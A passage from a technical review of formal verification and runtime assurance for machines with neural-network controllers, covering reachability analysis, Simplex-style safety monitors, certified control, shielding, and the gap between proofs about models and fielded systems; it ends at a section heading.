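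The ACAS Xu properties are more informative because their input regions have a physical meaning. But each property covers only the advisory at a single moment, and a series of individually reasonable advisories could still end in a collision. To rule that out, engineers have to analyse the network together with the motion of the aircraft.

### Closing the loop

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the machine can enter from given starting states. For a machine with a neural controller, the tool alternates between the network and the physics:

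1. Start with a set that contains every possible position and speed.
2. Compute bounds on the network's output over that set.
3. Compute a set that contains every motion the machine can make until the controller acts again, given those outputs.
4. Use the result as the starting set for the next cycle.

If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for the period analysed. The sets are usually overestimates, because exact ones would take too long to compute. Each cycle starts from the previous cycle's overestimate, so the excess can accumulate.

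Suppose the warehouse robot follows a line on the floor, and x is its distance from the line in metres, negative on the left. Once a second, a small network computes a correction u from x, and the robot moves to

x − 0.5u

Let the network be u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. The robot therefore halves its distance from the line every second. If it starts within 1 metre of the line, it is within 1 millimetre after ten seconds.

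A tool that uses plain ranges starts with x in [−1, 1] and correctly finds that u also lies in [−1, 1]. It then combines the two ranges as if x and u were unrelated, so its worst case is x = 1 with u = −1, which puts the robot 1.5 metres from the line. This case is impossible, because the robot would be on the right while the network corrected for a position on the left. Including it makes the tool's range grow by half in every cycle. Linear bounds preserve part of the relationship between x and u. With one simple choice of lines, the range shrinks by a quarter in every cycle.

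| Method | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranges | ±1.5 m | ±2.25 m | ±58 m |
| Simple linear bounds | ±0.75 m | ±0.56 m | ±0.06 m |
| True range | ±0.5 m | ±0.25 m | ±0.001 m |

An engineer who saw only the first row would conclude that the robot might leave the building. The result is correct but useless, since the true positions lie within 58 metres of the line. Better lines recover the true range in this example, and several tools search for good lines automatically. Another remedy is to divide the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each separately, which takes more computing time.

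### Emergency braking and the ARCH competition

Tran and Xiang report that researchers used reachability analysis to prove safety properties of an emergency braking system and an adaptive cruise control, with neural controllers of between 50 and 200 neurons. The braking study is a precedent for a guarantee that covers a learned controller and a moving vehicle together, not just the network. It did not extend to a camera because, according to Tran and Xiang, the methods of the time could not handle perception components.

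The ARCH workshop holds a yearly competition for closed-loop problems of this kind. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) found that results had improved on the previous year, with some tools running up to ten times faster. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that four tools took part in 2026, with the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. The organisers aim to show what existing tools can do and do not rank them. They caution that the benchmarks may suit some tools better than others.

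The benchmarks are small. In the cruise-control problem, the car in front suddenly slows down, and the tool must show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and acts every tenth of a second, so the analysis covers 50 cycles. The starting conditions vary only within narrow ranges. For example, the initial speed of the car behind is between 30 and 30.2.

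Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, is a closed-loop system related to ACAS Xu. It has nine networks, each with 100 hidden units. One network at a time advises a pilot whether to climb or descend, and the previous advisory determines which network is used next. The aircraft must never be within both 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. While the advisory is "clear of conflict", the pilot may choose any of three accelerations every second, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences in ten seconds. The tool therefore has to handle the branching familiar from model checking as well as the continuous motion.

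The four tools do not all analyse exactly the same system. Sasaki and colleagues note that immrax supports only controllers that react continuously. It therefore treats the controller in every benchmark as continuous, even if it updates only at intervals.

A five-second guarantee does not cover the sixth second. To cover an unlimited period, engineers can look for a set of safe states that the machine never leaves once it is inside. This is proof by induction, as in theorem proving. A second network can learn to describe the set. In the cersyve benchmark at VNN-COMP, tools try to verify such descriptions across a whole bounded state space. The benchmark's control tasks have only two to six state variables, and its networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

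### Cameras

A closed-loop proof for a machine with a camera requires a model of how the surroundings produce images, but no equation can turn an event such as a person stepping out from behind a shelf into pixels. For a cruise control that receives distance and speed as numbers, a few equations describe what happens next.

Some researchers replace the missing equation with another network, a generator trained to produce images. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this for an aircraft on a taxiway. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene. Its output image feeds into the steering network, so the verifier can treat the two as a single network with four inputs instead of thousands, which makes the problem much easier. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may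 not include, for example, a wet taxiway at sunset.

Perception also lacks provable requirements. "No collisions" is easy to state as a requirement for a whole vehicle, but Tran and Xiang find it difficult to work out what the image-processing network must do to meet it.

### Foundation models

Some developers now build robots and vehicles around foundation models, which are very large networks trained on broad collections of text and images and used for many tasks. These models are far larger than any network in the verification benchmarks. The vision transformers at VNN-COMP have two or three layers because their creators shrank them to make verification feasible, and they label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

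Foundation models are hard to verify for reasons besides their size. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argued that these models are also stochastic, so the same input can lead to different outputs, and that their tasks are too open-ended to specify completely. They propose leaving the foundation model itself largely unproven and verifying selected components around it.

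In the design proposed by Zheng and colleagues, the foundation model helps turn sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and degrees of uncertainty, and it can output "unknown". Conventional programs, rather than the model, then reason about this description and choose an action. Engineers can state precise requirements for the format of the description, the steps that convert it and the rules that act on it, and can prove that each part meets them. Zheng and colleagues do not rule out proofs about neural networks, but they want researchers to concentrate on properties that contribute to the safety of the whole machine.

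The proposal is a research agenda with no experimental results for a complete system. It also brings back model checking's division between perception and decision-making, and has the same main gap. Engineers could prove that the warehouse robot stops whenever the description contains a person or the word "unknown", but not that the description contains every person in front of the camera.

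## The case for checking a simple safety monitor

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned controller is safe can still limit the harm it can do. In an approach called runtime assurance, they let it control the machine but add a monitor that switches to a trusted fallback before the machine crosses a safety limit. They verify only the monitor, the fallback and the switch from the learned controller to the fallback, and leave the learned controller itself unproven.

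In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) describe a trend from correctness at design time towards runtime assurance. They doubt that engineers can analyse every cause of risk in advance when a machine's surroundings are complex. Zheng and colleagues include a runtime layer in their design for the same reason. This layer lets the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety hold.

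### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which Lui Sha described in 2001. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, one fast but unverified and the other slow but proven correct. The fast program may rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. A small verified program then checks in a single pass that the items are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program does.

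A steering or braking command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. The monitor therefore checks only whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out. In each control cycle, Simplex works as follows:

1. The untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The trusted controller, a simple and conservative program, stands ready with its own command, such as "brake".
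3. The monitor predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to.
4. The switching rule passes the command on if the trusted controller could still keep the machine safe from that state. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule in terms of two sets of states. The safe region contains the states in which nothing has gone wrong. The recovery region is the smaller set of states from which the trusted controller can always keep the machine inside the safe region. The switch to the trusted controller has to happen at the edge of the recovery region, because at the edge of the safe region it is too late.

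Suppose an outdoor version of the warehouse robot drives at 10 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle. It brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take effect 0.2 seconds after the monitor's decision. The distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 10 × 0.2 + 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 metres

The monitor must therefore switch before the gap falls to 12 metres. If it switches only when the gap is 10 metres, the robot covers 2 metres before the brakes act, leaving 8 metres to stop. It then hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres a second, even though the trusted controller has worked correctly. A monitor that runs ten times a second must also allow for the metre the robot covers between checks, so it must switch at any gap below 13 metres.

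The safety proof is a short induction. The robot starts with enough room to stop, and the monitor passes on a command only if there will still be enough room afterwards. The learned controller does not appear in the argument, so developers can retrain it without redoing the proof. The proof depends on the figures for braking and delay, which must hold for the real robot on a real floor.

Sha says engineers must also verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the trusted parts, and that the trusted parts run on time and work correctly despite the faults the designers have planned for. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose software contains a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle. Neither controller is learned, so the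 777 is a precedent for the architecture but not for its use with neural networks.

### Real-time reachability

A simple formula gives the boundary of the recovery region for a robot that brakes in a straight line. There is no such formula for a car among other moving cars. If engineers compute a boundary in advance for every possible situation, it may be very cautious. They can instead compute it while the car is driving.

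*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a monitor that repeatedly computes the set of states the vehicle can reach within a short time. If that set contains a collision, the trusted controller takes over. The time window is short because the computation has to finish before the next command is due.

Checks during operation can also replace the proof that the fallback is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that their design is safe even if neither controller has been proved safe. For the robot, the monitor could store a complete braking plan that it has already verified. It would accept a new command only if it could also verify a new plan for stopping afterwards, and would otherwise carry out the stored plan. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled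 groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

### Shielding

A shield blocks unsafe actions one at a time. Engineers compute it in advance from a model of the machine and its surroundings, using the same backward search as a model checker. It is mainly a tool for reinforcement learning, where the controller would otherwise try dangerous actions during training.

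Suppose a robot drives along a row of floor cells towards a parked forklift. It moves zero, one or two cells per step and can change its speed by only one cell per step. With two free cells ahead and a speed of one, it could accelerate to two and reach the last free cell without a collision. But it could then slow only to one, so it would hit the forklift on the next step. The backward search marks being in the last free cell at speed two as a lost state, so the shield removes "accelerate" one step earlier and leaves "keep speed" and "slow down" available.

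If people or other machines also move, the calculation becomes a game against them. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if the controller has a strategy that avoids violations forever, whatever the surroundings do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) places the shield either before the learner, where it offers only safe actions, or after the learner, where it replaces only unsafe actions.

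Both versions need a model of the surroundings, which takes time and skill to write. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that automatically generates a PRISM model from a simulated grid world. PRISM then computes the lowest achievable probability of disaster, such as slipping into lava or being caught by an adversary, and the user chooses a threshold for the shield. PRISM does this computation once, before training. However, a warehouse, unlike a grid world, has no exact rules from which to generate a model.

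### When the monitor's information is wrong

The stopping-distance rule works only if the monitor has the correct gap. If the monitor gets the gap from the camera's network and the network misses a person, the monitor treats the path as clear and lets the robot drive on. Jackson and colleagues point out that Simplex provides a second controller but no second perception system, so both controllers depend on the same interpretation of the sensor data.

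Giving the monitor its own simple perception may not be enough. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a car cannot at once be simple enough to verify, sensitive enough to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions, and tolerant enough to avoid needless braking. Their example is LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, in falling snow. A monitor that ignores a small share of nearby reflections may also ignore a motorcycle, while one that reacts to all of them will brake for snowflakes. A good snow filter would solve this but could make the monitor too complex to verify.

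Certified control, their alternative, leaves the filtering to the main controller but makes it supply evidence. With each proposed action, the controller submits a certificate that contains selected sensor readings. The sensor signs its readings, so the controller can choose among them but cannot invent any. To let the car continue, the monitor checks three things:

- Every LiDAR point in the certificate is at least the stopping distance away.
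- The points extend to the edges of the lane's cross section.
- The spaces between neighbouring points do not exceed a set limit.

An obstacle wider and taller than those spaces would block at least one of the beams, so no obstacle that large can be within the stopping distance. If the controller misclassifies an obstacle as snow and discards its points, it leaves a hole in the pattern and the monitor rejects the certificate.

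Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale racing car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates in the confetti when the way ahead was clear. It rejected them when the researchers made the controller filter out the cables. The researchers proved the monitor correct by hand. It has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller. All but 98 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, but a monitor that filtered snow itself would also have had to rely on such code.

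The guarantee covers only what the certificate can express. A tall, very thin pole can stand undetected between the points, and a paper bag can block the same beams as a rock. The method also requires the controller to produce evidence for its decisions, and a single network that turns images into steering commands does not produce any.

### Checking railway signs

LiDAR measures distance, but no sensor directly measures what a sign means. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) applies the idea to three German shunting signs that look alike. One means stop, and the other two allow the train to pass. Each sign contains two similar shapes, and the angle of the shapes distinguishes the signs. When a neural network reports a sign, the monitor looks for two outlines of similar size at the angle expected for that sign and rejects the report if it doesn't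 find them.

The researchers tested three sizes of network on 28,283 generated images containing 43,638 signs.

| Network | False detections without monitor | False detections with monitor | Share of signs found without monitor | Share of signs found with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 58% | 50% |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 61% | 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 52% | 47% |

A check took about 0.7 milliseconds, less than the network needed. The monitor removed almost every false detection, but it also rejected 10 to 15 per cent of the correct ones, and it cannot find signs that the network misses. Roßbach and Leuschel had also not yet verified the monitor's code.

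The same group showed the effect of those rejections in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024). They connected a real network and the certificate checker to a formal model of a train in a shunting yard. They also added a shield that has a map of the signals and stops the train if the network reports no signal where the map has one. They ran 500 simulations of each combination.

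| Safeguards | Distance travelled (model units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Certificate checker only | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Shield only | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Shield, and checker for all but stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |
| Shield and checker | 216.8 | 63.0% |

The train without safeguards was safe only because it stopped almost immediately for a stop signal that did not exist. With the shield alone, 86 of the 500 runs still led to a dangerous situation, and adding the checker more than doubled that number. Gruteser and colleagues traced some of these cases to signals that first allowed the train to pass and then changed to stop. The network had already found the signal, so the shield no longer intervened. The checker rejected the new stop signal, so the train ran past it.

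Rejecting doubtful signals makes a train safer when the signal is "pass", but can make it more dangerous when the signal is "stop". When the researchers exempted stop signals from the check, safety recovered to nearly the level of the shield alone. Engineers therefore have to verify safeguards in combination, because two that each look sensible can interfere with each other.

### Independent sensors on a taxiing aircraft

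Another way to address the perception problem is to give the monitor different sensors. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) found simulated conditions in which an experimental Boeing system strayed far from the centre line or left the runway. Collins Aerospace later built a safety architecture around Boeing's taxiing platform as part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

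*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line without the neural network. One uses satellite positioning, another detects the painted line with conventional image processing, and the third adds up accelerations from inertial sensors. A selector chooses the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then compares the aircraft's current position and predicted stopping point with the limits, and orders the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Cofer's team generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct.

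To test the architecture, the team deliberately trained a network poorly, on morning images only, and ran it in a simulated afternoon. They also ran a network trained on afternoon images at noon. The monitors intervened both times to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer reports no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the architecture can contain a planted defect, but not how reliably it would contain others. DARPA (2020) reports that researchers in the programme also integrated tools with a small test-bed aircraft. One was an "eyes-closed" safety kernel, which detects anomalous inputs, such as an obstacle in the aircraft's path, and determines a safe response.

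NASA researchers have tested this separation in flight on an unmanned aircraft whose safety functions run independently of its unassured autopilot (Ancel, 2024). The safety functions assess risk in real time and can start a contingency manoeuvre automatically or through a pilot.

Separate sensors, like separately written versions of a program, help only to the extent that they fail independently. Thick fog, for example, can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. Satellite positioning doesn't depend on light or weather the way a camera does. It can locate a runway on a map, but it can't detect a person who has walked onto the runway.

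### The price of caution

A monitor that intervenes too often makes the machine less useful. If the monitor runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 10,000, the machine stops unnecessarily about every 17 minutes.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) reports this drawback for a controller trained by reinforcement learning to follow a path. Simplex kept the vehicle within the required 0.9 metres of the path but lowered its average speed. Switching between controllers too quickly can make a machine unstable, so the design enforced a wait of 12.45 seconds between switches, during which the slower trusted controller stayed in charge. Sharp turns also led to situations that the reachability analysis had not covered, although the vehicle still met the safety requirement. The researchers then ran the controller on a Husky, a wheeled outdoor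 robot.

In the original Simplex, the trusted controller keeps control once it takes over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, add a rule for returning control to the network. They also retrain the network after it proposes an unsafe command, so that it should need fewer interventions.

The taxiing aircraft's "slow" command is a less drastic remedy. It shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors more time to improve their estimates. For the robot, halving the speed from 10 to 5 metres a second cuts the stopping distance from 12 metres to 3.5, so it can keep going in many situations where it would otherwise have to stop.

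### Machines that cannot simply stop

A warehouse robot can usually stop without causing harm, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a collision, and an aeroplane in flight cannot stop at all. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their approach becomes more problematic when the intervention is itself risky, because a bug in the controller can trigger an intervention even when the proposed action was safe.

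When a machine can't simply stop, the usual solution is a fallback that keeps it moving. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) presents a collision-avoidance system in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The runtime system predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks whether each route keeps them far enough apart, and selects one. The demonstrations included a moving area of bad weather and an intentionally defective network. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) applies runtime assurance to spacecraft that inspect one another in orbit, which also can't simply stop, using drones in place of the spacecraft.

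Such fallbacks are harder to verify than a brake. The backup planner has to work for every encounter the designers allow, and the monitor has to predict what the other aircraft will do. Cofer had already asked in a 2020 presentation whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. For an aircraft on a taxiway, they could use satellite positioning as the monitor and a halt command as the backup. A car's fallback on a motorway may have to find a gap in the traffic and pull over, which requires much of the same perception that made the learned controller hard to verify.

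## Whether a proof about a model holds for the fielded system

The proofs described so far are about models, such as a list of 12 states, a table of camera errors or a few equations for a moving car. The main technical disagreement about formal methods for learning machines is how much these proofs are worth once a machine is in service. Critics expect the real machine and its surroundings to differ from the model in ways nobody has listed. Defenders reply that a proof at least requires its assumptions to be written down, so engineers can check them.

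### System, environment and property

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), describe the three inputs to a verifier: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment and a property P. The claim to prove is

S ∥ E ⊨ P

or in words, "S, running together with E, satisfies P". For the warehouse robot, S contains the braking rule and the camera, E describes how people move, and P is "never Go while a person is in the path".

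A proof establishes only that a model of the system, S, satisfies a property, P, in a model of the environment, E. People write all three. The result carries over to the real robot if S covers everything the robot can do, E covers everything its surroundings can do, and P expresses what people need. If any of these conditions fails, a correct proof can mislead.

*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) identifies three assumptions behind existing proofs about moving machines. The first is that the machine already has the positions of all relevant objects, at least within a known error. The second is that the designer has a complete model of the decisions that the machine and everyone around it might make. The third is that the equations of motion predict the effects of those decisions accurately enough.

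Their example is a car approaching a stop sign. It may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)

where m − x is the distance to the sign, v the speed, b the braking, A the maximum acceleration and ε the longest time between decisions. A theorem prover can establish that a car following this rule never passes the sign.

Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres a second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared, accelerates at up to 2 and decides every tenth of a second. The rule lets it accelerate if the sign is at least 11.41 metres away. From exactly that distance, it can speed up for a tenth of a second, then brake and stop at the sign. But if the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it passes the sign at about 6.5 metres a second. The car followed the rule and the proof is correct, but the value used for the braking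 rate, b, was wrong. The formula also requires the sign's position, which the car has to work out from camera images.

### Properties that nobody can write down

A pedestrian is harder to define than a stop line. Seshia and colleagues consider an emergency braking system whose network must distinguish pedestrians and vehicles from other objects. To prove the network correct in the classical sense, an engineer would need a formal definition of each type of road user, which Seshia and colleagues call "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The definition of a pedestrian would have to include a child in a dinosaur costume and exclude a shop-window dummy.

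The lack of a definition also makes it harder to verify a large system part by part, because each part needs its own requirement. Engineers can avoid the problem by stating a requirement for the whole vehicle, such as a minimum distance from every object. They can also write partial requirements for perception. Fulton and colleagues suggest, for example, that an object should not cease to exist when something passes in front of it, and that certain changes in lighting should not change the network's output. These requirements are useful but insufficient, since a network that consistently overlooks a person could satisfy both.

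Even a simple requirement can lose its meaning when it is formalised. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, verified software for a robotic arm that captures space debris. One requirement was that the software generate "several candidate grasping points". Their formal version requires the number of candidates to be at least zero, so even an empty list satisfies it.

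### What the environment model leaves out

Formal verification has traditionally succeeded on systems such as device drivers, which the environment can affect only through a well-defined interface. Seshia and colleagues point out that it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter in an autonomous car's environment.

The 12-state warehouse model assumes that a person moves at most one zone per step. If the staff start using scooters, someone can reach the robot's path from far away in one step. The robot is still acting on the previous "clear" reading, so it drives on. The original proof for the perfect camera is still correct for the model, but the model no longer describes this warehouse.

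As in abstraction, a common precaution is to let the model's environment do more than the real one can. Seshia and colleagues warn that for autonomous systems this tends to produce too many false alarms to be useful. For example, if people in the model can appear anywhere at any moment, no moving robot can be proved safe. The engineer therefore has to exclude some of the environment's possible behaviour from the model, and the proof doesn't cover situations where that behaviour occurs.

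*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) presents a method that keeps a machine safe while it learns, provided that a fixed worst-case model of the environment is correct. The paper lists the fixed model as a limitation and warns that users may believe their system is guaranteed safe when they have specified the environment or the property poorly.

### The debris-grasping study

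The model of the system can also differ from the code and hardware. In the debris study, a spacecraft with a camera, an arm and a gripper must grasp a spent rocket motor and pull it closer. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a June 2024 workshop, includes the study as one of 11 case studies and notes that machine learning is "not central" to it. It is therefore evidence about models of autonomous machines in general rather than about trained components.

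Farrell and colleagues wrote 20 requirements for a system that was already almost complete. They translated two parts of its Python software into Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier automatically proved the stated conditions. But the original used library functions that Dafny lacked, so the researchers wrote simplified versions. One of these removes distant points from the camera's three-dimensional image. If no points would remain, the Dafny version returns the original image, which let the researchers prove that the result is never empty. The proof applies to the Python software only if its library function also never returns an empty image. Dafny also uses exact real numbers, whereas the robot's computer rounds them.

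The researchers generated monitors from some of the other requirements and used them to check recordings from a simulator and a physical testbed. Two requirements that the simulated robot met failed on the testbed:

- The gripper was supposed to apply a force of 180 newtons. This was its maximum, and the hardware could not always reach it.
- The arm was supposed to pull the target a minimum distance, but its safety mode stopped it earlier.

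Farrell and colleagues changed the requirements to match the hardware. They accepted a force of 100 to 180 newtons, a range they had determined by experiment, and reduced the minimum pulling distance by a third. Loosening a requirement after a failure can hide a real problem, but the new force requirement still ruled out a force too weak to hold the target. When the researchers deliberately reduced the force to 40 newtons, the target slipped out of the gripper and the monitors reported the violation.

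The testbed is itself a model of space. The researchers assumed the target would be motionless relative to the spacecraft, and acknowledge that a deployed system would need a way to check this. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), which looks back on the study, describes the monitors as a way to bridge the gap between system models and reality.

### Change after deployment

A proof that applied to the machine at release may not apply a year later. Retraining changes the system, new working conditions change its environment, and new laws or experience in service can change the properties people expect it to have. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* warns that such changes can invalidate earlier verification and limit how much of it engineers can reuse.

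How much work engineers have to repeat after a change depends on the proof. The stop-sign proof holds for any positive value of b, so a car with weaker brakes needs a new measurement of b but no new proof. With b = 3, the same rule forbids acceleration within 18.35 metres of the sign. A proof about a network's individual weights must be redone after retraining. The workshop report recommends designs in which each component has its own assumptions and guarantees. Engineers could then replace one component and show that the replacement meets the same guarantee, without redoing the rest. For perception, this works only to the extent that someone can write the guarantee.

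Fulton and colleagues argue that change is an even bigger problem for purely statistical evidence, because the slightest modification requires complete recertification. They cite the fatal accidents involving the Boeing 737 MAX and an Uber test car in Arizona as warnings against assuming that a small modification preserves safety. The objection is weaker for a scenario library, because developers can rerun it after a change.

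### Explicit and hidden assumptions

The defenders' main reply to the critics is that tests also depend on assumptions but a clean test record does not reveal them, whereas an engineer must ask how well the car brakes before applying the stop-sign rule.

Fulton and colleagues want autonomous machines to include explicit modelling assumptions and check them continually during operation. If a car's model assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared and the car measures 3, it has detected a false assumption. The designer doesn't need to anticipate water, ice and worn tyres separately, because they all affect the same measurement.

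The reply only partly succeeds, because a model also contains assumptions that its author never noticed. The warehouse model's rule about how far people can move, for example, implicitly assumed that there were no scooters. A check may also come too late, since the car detects the wet road only when it brakes. Errors in perception are harder still to detect, as the work on perception contracts showed.

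Some researchers have tried to make the assumption about perception testable. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a system that trains an object detector on a few labelled images, then uses the detected positions to enforce safety rules while the rest of the system learns. The safety proof still depends on the detector, but developers can measure how well the detector works.

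A machine that detects a false assumption also has to respond to it. In experiments with the Atari game Road Runner, Fulton and colleagues found that penalising the learning program for attempting unsafe actions made it perform worse and did not keep it away from unsafe states. Another version learned the effects of its own actions and derived much better safety constraints than those the researchers had supplied. They call these experiments exploratory, and a video game has far simpler rules than a road.

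### The robot-handover study

If a proof, a simulation and a physical trial give different answers, engineers can use the disagreement to find out what is wrong with each. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) did this in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* with BERT 2, a humanoid robot that hands a table leg to a person. The robot should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The requirement was that at least 95 per cent of handovers succeed.

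The researchers began with a probabilistic model in PRISM and guessed that each sensor was right 95 per cent of the time. They then compared the model with simulations and with 100 handovers to ten volunteers, and corrected it step by step.

| Method | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| First PRISM model | 99.9995% |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Trials with volunteers, 100 handovers | 88% |
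| Simulation after tuning, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| PRISM model with measured sensor error rates | 99.9995% |
| The same model with one reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| With dropped objects added | 88.2% |
| With motion-planning crashes added | 88.0% |

The first model met the requirement comfortably, but the real robot did not. Replacing the guessed error rates with measured ones made almost no difference, because the model let the robot keep taking readings until all three sensors agreed. The researchers had measured errors per handover, so they changed the model to take one reading from each sensor. The final figure is then a simple product of the chances that the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the motion planner all work:

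0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

Each method revealed something the others had missed. The simulation showed that the robot could drop the object, which the PRISM model had left out. But it greatly exaggerated the problem, with drops in 20 per cent of runs, compared with 3 of 100 separate tests on the physical robot. After tuning, one of the 500 simulations exposed a crash in the motion-planning software that no volunteer had encountered.

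The close agreement at the end is weaker evidence than it looks, because Webster and colleagues took the model's error rates from the trials with volunteers and tuned the simulator to match them. Neither result is therefore an independent prediction of the 88 per cent. A stronger test would be to predict the success rate for a new group, such as people who are tired or distracted, and then measure it. The study's conclusion applies only when people are trying to complete the task, as all the volunteers were.

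### Assurance cases

An assurance case joins such evidence into a written argument. It starts with a claim about the whole machine, breaks it down into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. For the warehouse robot, part of it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could invalidate it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops after an "occupied" reading | Model checking of the braking rule | A change to the rule |
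| The camera misses at most one approaching person in 10,000 | 30,000 representative approaches without a miss | Retraining or new lighting |
| Nobody moves faster than the model allows | Site rules and measurements | Scooters |
| The robot stops within the modelled time | Brake tests on the actual floor | Worn brakes or a wet floor |

The last column tells engineers which evidence to renew after a change. It also shows that the proof supports only one of the claims.

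*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a larger example for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables and avoids obstacles. Its developers set out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses diagrams to connect claims to evidence. They verified the neural networks that interpret sonar images and aspects of the closed loop, and used simulations to validate their models. During operation, the vehicle recalculates which states it could reach, to allow for uncertainty about its surroundings.

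The workshop report leaves open how to combine results of such different kinds. One of its questions is whether different techniques are verifying the same property. In the handover study, the simulations and the trials with volunteers checked different properties. The requirement "if the human is ready, the robot shall hand over the object" held in all 446 simulations that tested it, but in only 88 of 98 trials. The simulator's check counted the human as ready when the sensors reported it, so it ignored sensor errors. In the trials, the researchers judged readiness from what the person was doing. An assurance case that listed both results under the same claim would have counted evidence about the control software as evidence about the whole robot.

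### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Failures in service would be the most direct evidence, if investigators compared each one with the assumptions of the proof. There are four possibilities:

- All the assumptions held, but the machine violated the property. The proof or the verification tool must then contain an error.
- A stated assumption was false. Investigators should then ask whether a monitor detected this in time.
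- The cause was something that the model left out and nobody had stated as an assumption.
- The machine satisfied the property but still caused harm, so the property was wrong.

The defenders' case would be strong if most failures occurred because a stated assumption didn't hold, and monitors usually gave enough warning. But if most failures came from something the model left out or from badly chosen properties, a proof about the model would offer limited protection in the field, as the critics argue.

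All 12 failures in the handover trials came from outside the first PRISM model. In two, the robot dropped the object. In the other ten, a sensor error caused the whole handover to fail, although the model allowed further readings. This supports the critics' view of the first model, but once the researchers had identified the omissions, they could correct it in a few lines. NASA's Remote Agent had a similar failure in actual operation when it deadlocked in space, in code that programmers had written after the model check.

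Counting failures alone would understate the value of proofs, because errors that developers repair before release never appear in the field record. Investigators would also need failure rates per hour for similar machines developed with and without proofs. No public record of this kind seems to exist for machines with learned components. Operators could start one by logging the quantities a proof depends on, such as the braking achieved and the speed of the nearest person, so that investigators can check them after a failure.

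## Why engineers without formal-methods training resist the tools

In most industries, engineers rarely produce proofs, even for conventional software. Researchers have been asking them why since at least the early 1990s. Nearly all of the answers are about conventional software, and many are about formal methods in general, including theorem proving and some static analysis (examining a program's text without running it).

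### Training, tools or cost

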